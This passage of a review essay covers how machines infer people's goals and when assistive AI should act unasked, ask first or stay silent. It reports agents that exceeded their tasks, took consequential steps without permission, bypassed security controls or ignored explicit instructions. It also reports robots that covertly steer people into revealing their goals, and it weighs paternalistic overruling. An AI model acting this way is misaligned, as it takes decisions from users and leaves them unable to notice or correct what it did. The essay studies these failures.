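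Given four similar options, people chose the right one 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When the models had to produce their own answers, the best, GPT-4.1, scored 55%. An automatic judge gave a full point for a relevant answer and half a point for a borderline one, so the score is not simply the percentage of relevant answers. The judge agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

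Larger models did better. In the Qwen family, the score for answers the models produced themselves rose from 25% with three billion parameters to 50% with 72 billion. This supports the view that scale can replace some built-in assumptions. The best models are now much stronger than GPT-4.1. But the participants followed scripts with an intended answer, and real behaviour is often more ambiguous.

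The benchmark also uses "goal" for the task the assistant should carry out. In one script, a leaf blower won't start. The person's goal is to get it running, while the assistant's task might be to find repair instructions. A model could suggest these after recognising that the machine is broken, without working out what the person was trying to do with it.

### Tests built around failure

Videos of accidents are a more direct source of evidence. In 2020, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick published a large collection of videos of people's actions going wrong. The next year, Epstein and Vondrick trained a network on such videos to predict what the person had been trying to do. It matched or outperformed networks trained on large labelled collections of successful actions, so the choice of examples can matter as much as their number.

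Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that more data of the same kind cannot always separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, and that machines working among people would benefit from human-like assumptions. Videos of successful reaches have this limitation because the goal and the outcome match. Language models may partly avoid it, since people often write about failure. For example, the sentence "she tried to open the jar but couldn't" includes both the goal and the outcome.

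A model could still score well on videos of accidents by recognising familiar scenes, for example that a person next to a fallen ladder was probably climbing it. To rule this out, researchers could show video models the matched scenes that psychologists use with infants, such as one where an adult drops a toy and one where the adult teases with it. A model that relies on familiar scenes should give the same answer for both.

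Such a test should also measure what the machine does. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had language models work together in simulated homes where each had information that the others lacked. On the harder tasks, the seven models tested answered an average of 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. This is partly by design, since the researchers generated the harder tasks using examples that such models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Like the 14-month-olds who could link a woman to a toy but did not reliably hand her that toy, a model may have information about someone without using it to help.

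### Which assumptions a machine needs

The evidence differs for each assumption.

| Assumption | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People want particular objects more than particular places | Supported for small networks | The Bayesian model scored 99.7%, but Hein and Diepold's transformer learned much of this from data |
| Different people want different things | Partly supported for small networks | The 2021 networks and Hein and Diepold's transformer stayed at chance, but a later small network that read the scene's layout directly learned enough from the same training episodes to score about 75% |
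| People take efficient routes | Unneeded as a built-in rule | Even the 2021 networks learned it from videos |
| Some goals are more plausible than others | Supported, with a small effect | Removing the check cost Zhang and colleagues' model about two percentage points |
| Several goals may fit the same action | Supported, with a large effect | The speed-up fell by almost half when the model could make only one guess |
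| People make mistakes | Supported by small planning models, untested in these comparisons of large models | Limited planning can explain a botched plan |
| People work harder for what they value more | Untested in these comparisons | None of the tasks varied effort to show how much someone valued a goal |

Large models may already have learned all seven assumptions from text and video. But a model that has learned to expect people to act efficiently, and not that they make mistakes, could do well on every benchmark in which people succeed and still misjudge the goal of the player who wastes her only key.

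## When an assistive machine should act on an inferred goal

Many 18-month-olds help a stranger within seconds, unasked. It is tempting to want the same from assistive AI, meaning software or robots that help people reach their own goals. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Toddlers help promptly and without a request.
2. They usually guess correctly what the person wants.
3. When they guess wrong, they do little harm.
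4. Machines are in the same position, so they should also help promptly and without a request.

The experiments support the first step for simple reaches, though in several studies only about half of toddlers helped. The researchers made the second step much easier by giving the adult one obvious goal and putting the right object near the child. Hobbs and Spelke's 14-month-olds often handed over the wrong toy when the woman was not reaching for either.

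The third step is true mainly because toddlers are small and weak. A toddler who brings the wrong toy wastes a few seconds, and the adult sees and corrects the mistake. Adults also keep knives and medicines out of reach.

The argument fails at its fourth step. A program can delete a folder or send a payment before its user notices, and the user may be unable to undo it. If a company puts the same model in a million homes, the same misreading can happen in all of them. The argument still works for a machine whose mistakes are as minor and easy to undo as a toddler's, such as a robot that only hands people pens.

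### How sure a machine should be

In an invented example, a man pushes some papers to the edge of his desk. A robot estimates a 70% chance that he wants to be rid of them. It could move them to a tray or shred them. Suppose that the right help is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0 and the wrong help costs C. If p is the chance of being right, the expected value of acting is:

value of acting = 10 × p − C × (1 − p)

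Suppose a robot has inferred a person's goal with probability p of being right, and that acting gains 10 if it is right and loses C if it is wrong. The expected value of acting is then 10p − C(1 − p), which is above zero when p is greater than C/(10 + C). Moving the wrong papers to the tray is easy to reverse, so let C be 2. The robot then needs a probability above only about 0.17. Shredding the wrong papers is much worse, so let C be 90, which raises the threshold to 0.9. At a probability of 0.7, the expected value is 6.4 for using the tray and −20 for shredding.

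The robot could also ask first and go ahead only if the man says yes. Asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1. At a probability of 0.7, asking first is worth 6 in both cases, which is slightly worse than using the tray straight away but far better than shredding straight away. The table shows the best choice at other probabilities.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Do nothing | Ask first | Act at once |
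|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the papers to a tray | 2 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| Shred the papers | 90 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

If the robot can ask the man, it should be almost certain that he wants something shredded before shredding it without asking. Asking would be even more useful if his answer told the robot what he wanted instead.

The calculation assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate. If it shreds papers whenever it is 99.5% sure, but is right only 90% of the time, the expected value falls from 9.5 to zero. Overconfidence matters much less with the tray.

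### Agents that do more than people asked

Some users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, already report that the agents do too much without asking or ask permission needlessly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The model found 6,623. In 498 of them the agent did work outside the task, and in 276 it took a consequential step without asking. Only 81 were complaints about needless requests for permission. These counts do not show how common each problem is, because people tend to post about what annoys or alarms them.

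The researchers also had 73 experienced users rate written scenarios from 1 (not at all serious) to 5 (extremely serious), with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure. Needless asking averaged 1.93, one of the lowest scores, while bypassing a security control averaged 4.24. This supports assigning a small penalty to asking a question in the example, though users may find an agent that interrupts all day more tiresome than a short description suggests.

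Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they counted taking a consequential step without asking among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. Designers therefore cannot rely on users to correct an agent the way adults correct a toddler. An adult sees at once that a child has brought the wrong toy, but a user may not find out for days what an agent has changed.

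Mittal and colleagues also describe a study by Pochampally and others, in which users often regretted letting an agent act when it overstepped its authority, even if they rated the result a success. So correct help may be worth less when nobody has authorised it. If moving the right papers unasked were worth 7 instead of 10, acting with a 0.7 probability of being right would be worth 4.3, and the robot should ask even about the tray.

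### Robots that get people to reveal their goals

A robot can sometimes find out what a person wants without asking, by choosing actions that lead the person to reveal it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that takes turns with a person to cook one of 30 meals. Only the person knows which meal it is. The robot tends to choose steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person to take the step that reveals the meal. For example, if the ingredients so far would suit a salad or a stew, the robot fetches another ingredient that both need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl for a salad or the pan for a stew.

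The researchers call such a moment a critical decision point. They measure how revealing a moment is by comparing what people with different goals would do next:

M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the set of probabilities for the next action of a person with goal i, and D measures how much two such sets differ. The sum covers every pair of goals. If people would do the same thing whatever they were cooking, M is zero and the robot learns nothing by watching.

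In simulations, the meals needed 18.7 steps on average. With this method the pair took 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 when the robot concentrated on gaining information and 11.0 when it updated its beliefs and acted on its best guess. But the simulated cooks never changed their minds, and the robot was given all the possible meals in advance. The test with a real robot covered only two meals, and one of the researchers was the cook. The pair took one extra step for one meal and three for the other, compared with seven to ten with the other methods.

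Mistakes in the robot's early steps were also easy to undo, since putting back an unwanted spoon is simpler than taking tomato out of a smoothie. But a person can decline to answer a question, while they may not realise that a robot is steering them towards a choice that reveals their goal. Ghose and colleagues used the same technique to help a robot catch people sooner at hide-and-seek, so a machine that learns someone's goal quickly does not necessarily help them achieve it.

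### Assistance games

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a general way to design machines that are unsure what people want. They modelled helping as a game in which the person and the machine share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses, the two take turns:

1. The person has a goal that the robot cannot observe.
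2. The person acts.
3. The robot updates its estimate of the goal and acts in turn.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal.

A robot in this position has a reason to ask before it shreds the papers, because it loses whenever the man does. It must also consider how the man usually behaves. If he knows that the robot is learning from him, he might hold a sheet over the shredder to show what he means. A robot that expects him to do this can learn more from the gesture than one that assumes he is ignoring the robot.

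*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant and a person who interact over many rounds. After each round, the assistant finds out how good the outcome was but not what the person preferred, so it cannot calculate how well a different response would have done. It has to learn partly by trying different responses, which is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, as with moving a tray, but not when it is permanent, as with shredding a document.

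A robot's uncertainty about a person's goal protects that person only while it lasts, because a robot that becomes confident for bad reasons will stop asking. For example, if it assumes that people plan perfectly, it will conclude that the player who wasted her only key wanted the blue gem, and will help her get it.

### Helping without inferring a goal

A machine can also widen a person's options and let them choose. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce. Someone who can produce eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a robot unlocks a door and doubles that number to 16, their empowerment rises to 4 bits.

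Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) built assistants that aimed to increase a person's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of text that another model rates as sufficiently predictable, and then stop. It writes the routine parts and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't have to identify the programmer's goal, but it still depends on a guess about what the programmer would have typed.

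*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that gives its user more options can leave a bystander with fewer, as when a robot clears boxes from one doorway and stacks them in front of the next. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring how wide a range of goals each person could attain and combining the results across everyone affected. The measure does not use people's actual goals, on the grounds that these change and are hard to identify.

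The main weakness of widening a person's options without inferring their goal is that the new options may not help them get what they want. If a man is reaching for a marker, a robot that unlocks every cupboard in the room gives him more options but little help. Some people want fewer options, such as someone who asks a friend to hide the chocolate. Widening options is probably most useful when a machine has little idea what a person wants, or when acting on a wrong guess would do serious harm.

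### When to step in and when to stay silent

Toddlers' helping is impressive partly because they do much less when nobody has a problem. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated homes to test whether machines are as selective. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while his mistake makes no difference, then fetch the apple from the refrigerator once he looks for it and cannot find it. In other scenes, a person searches for something or repeatedly fails at an action, and the robot has to work out the person's goal.

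The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person believes those things are. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that called for help, and stayed silent in 99.9% of those that did not. It completed the task in only 14% of episodes, and in none without the record of beliefs. GPT-5.4 without this system stepped in on time in 11% of cases and completed 4% of tasks. One video model had a perfect score for staying silent because it never acted at all.

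Waiting until a person is stuck is a good rule for apples, because David loses only a little time, but it could leave him seriously hurt if he mistook a bottle of bleach for water. Even 12-month-olds point out an unpleasant object before an adult comes across it.

In *Omni-Life*, Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of spoken help. They played 400 videos to 12 versions of live AI assistants and gave each assistant a written task, such as counting cups. The assistant needed to speak at 555 moments across 290 of the videos and stay silent throughout the other 110. The right response could depend on who was in the scene, since a staircase is an obstacle for someone in a wheelchair but not for most people who can walk.

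The best assistant handled 4.48% of the 290 videos without a mistake, while four people who took the same test averaged 53.1%. Assistants that spoke up more often also tended to speak when they should not have.

| Who watched | Needed moments handled correctly and on time | Silent videos handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, on average | 62.3% | 91.8% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% |
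| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% |

Gemini correctly answered 78% of multiple-choice questions about what to say, so its main difficulty was recognising when to say it. When the researchers repeated the task to it every five seconds, it handled 20.5% of the moments when it needed to speak, but its remarks during periods when it should have been silent rose from about 0.6 to 5.2 per minute. Allowing an extra ten seconds improved no assistant's score by more than six percentage points, so slowness was not the main problem.

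Some help was prompt but wrong. When a man fell in a bathroom, MiniCPM-o 4.5 advised mopping up the water and lifting him immediately, although it was safer to call for help and not rush to move him. All the assistants also had the advantage of a written task, whereas a machine that helps unasked must also work out what to watch for.

### Instructions and inferred needs

When someone has given an instruction, a machine has to decide how much weight to give its own guesses about what they want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. This version asks models to serve what people value and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. An instruction is therefore strong evidence of a person's goal, but it can still be mistaken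 or incomplete. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on two mistakes a model can make: following instructions only literally, which fails in cases users did not foresee, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgment with the model's, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond to new information or more time to think, and to raise the matter when appropriate. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

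Under this approach, a robot would tell the woman who points to the broken cup that it has a hole, and offer her the intact one. Most three-year-olds hand her the intact cup, often with an explanation. The difference hardly matters while both cups are on the table, but it would if the robot had already thrown the broken one away.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The document also describes what OpenAI intends, which may differ from what its models do. Mittal and colleagues collected failures from users of several companies' agents, and in 863 of them the agent ignored an explicit instruction.

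### Whether machines should overrule people

Paternalistic helping goes further than a warning because it overrules the person. One argument for letting machines do this is that people often lack a relevant fact that a machine may have. People also sometimes make hasty requests they would soon regret, and in an emergency they may be unable to ask for anything. A machine that does exactly what it is told in such cases contributes to the harm rather than staying neutral.

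The main argument against acting on an inferred goal is that a machine can be right about the facts and wrong about how much a person cares about them. Someone may know that chocolate will make them ill and still think it is worth eating. People also can't learn from their mistakes if they never see them. And a company that decides what is good for its users decides for all of them at once, perhaps in its own interest and without their knowledge.

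When a person lacks a fact, a machine can usually supply it and leave the decision to them, which gives most of the benefit with little of the risk. When there is no time to explain or the person cannot respond, as when a child runs towards a road or a man is lying unconscious, a robot has good reason to act at once. But the case for overruling an adult is weak when they know the facts, have time to think and are the only one at risk.

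People can also authorise a machine in advance to resist their later instructions. A woman might tell her assistant never to send emails for her after midnight, then order it at one in the morning to send one. Her latest instruction is better evidence of what she wants now, but she gave the earlier one for this situation. When she made the rule, the assistant could have asked her how hard it should be to override. She might have chosen a ten-minute delay, which would give her time to reconsider and still leave the decision to her.
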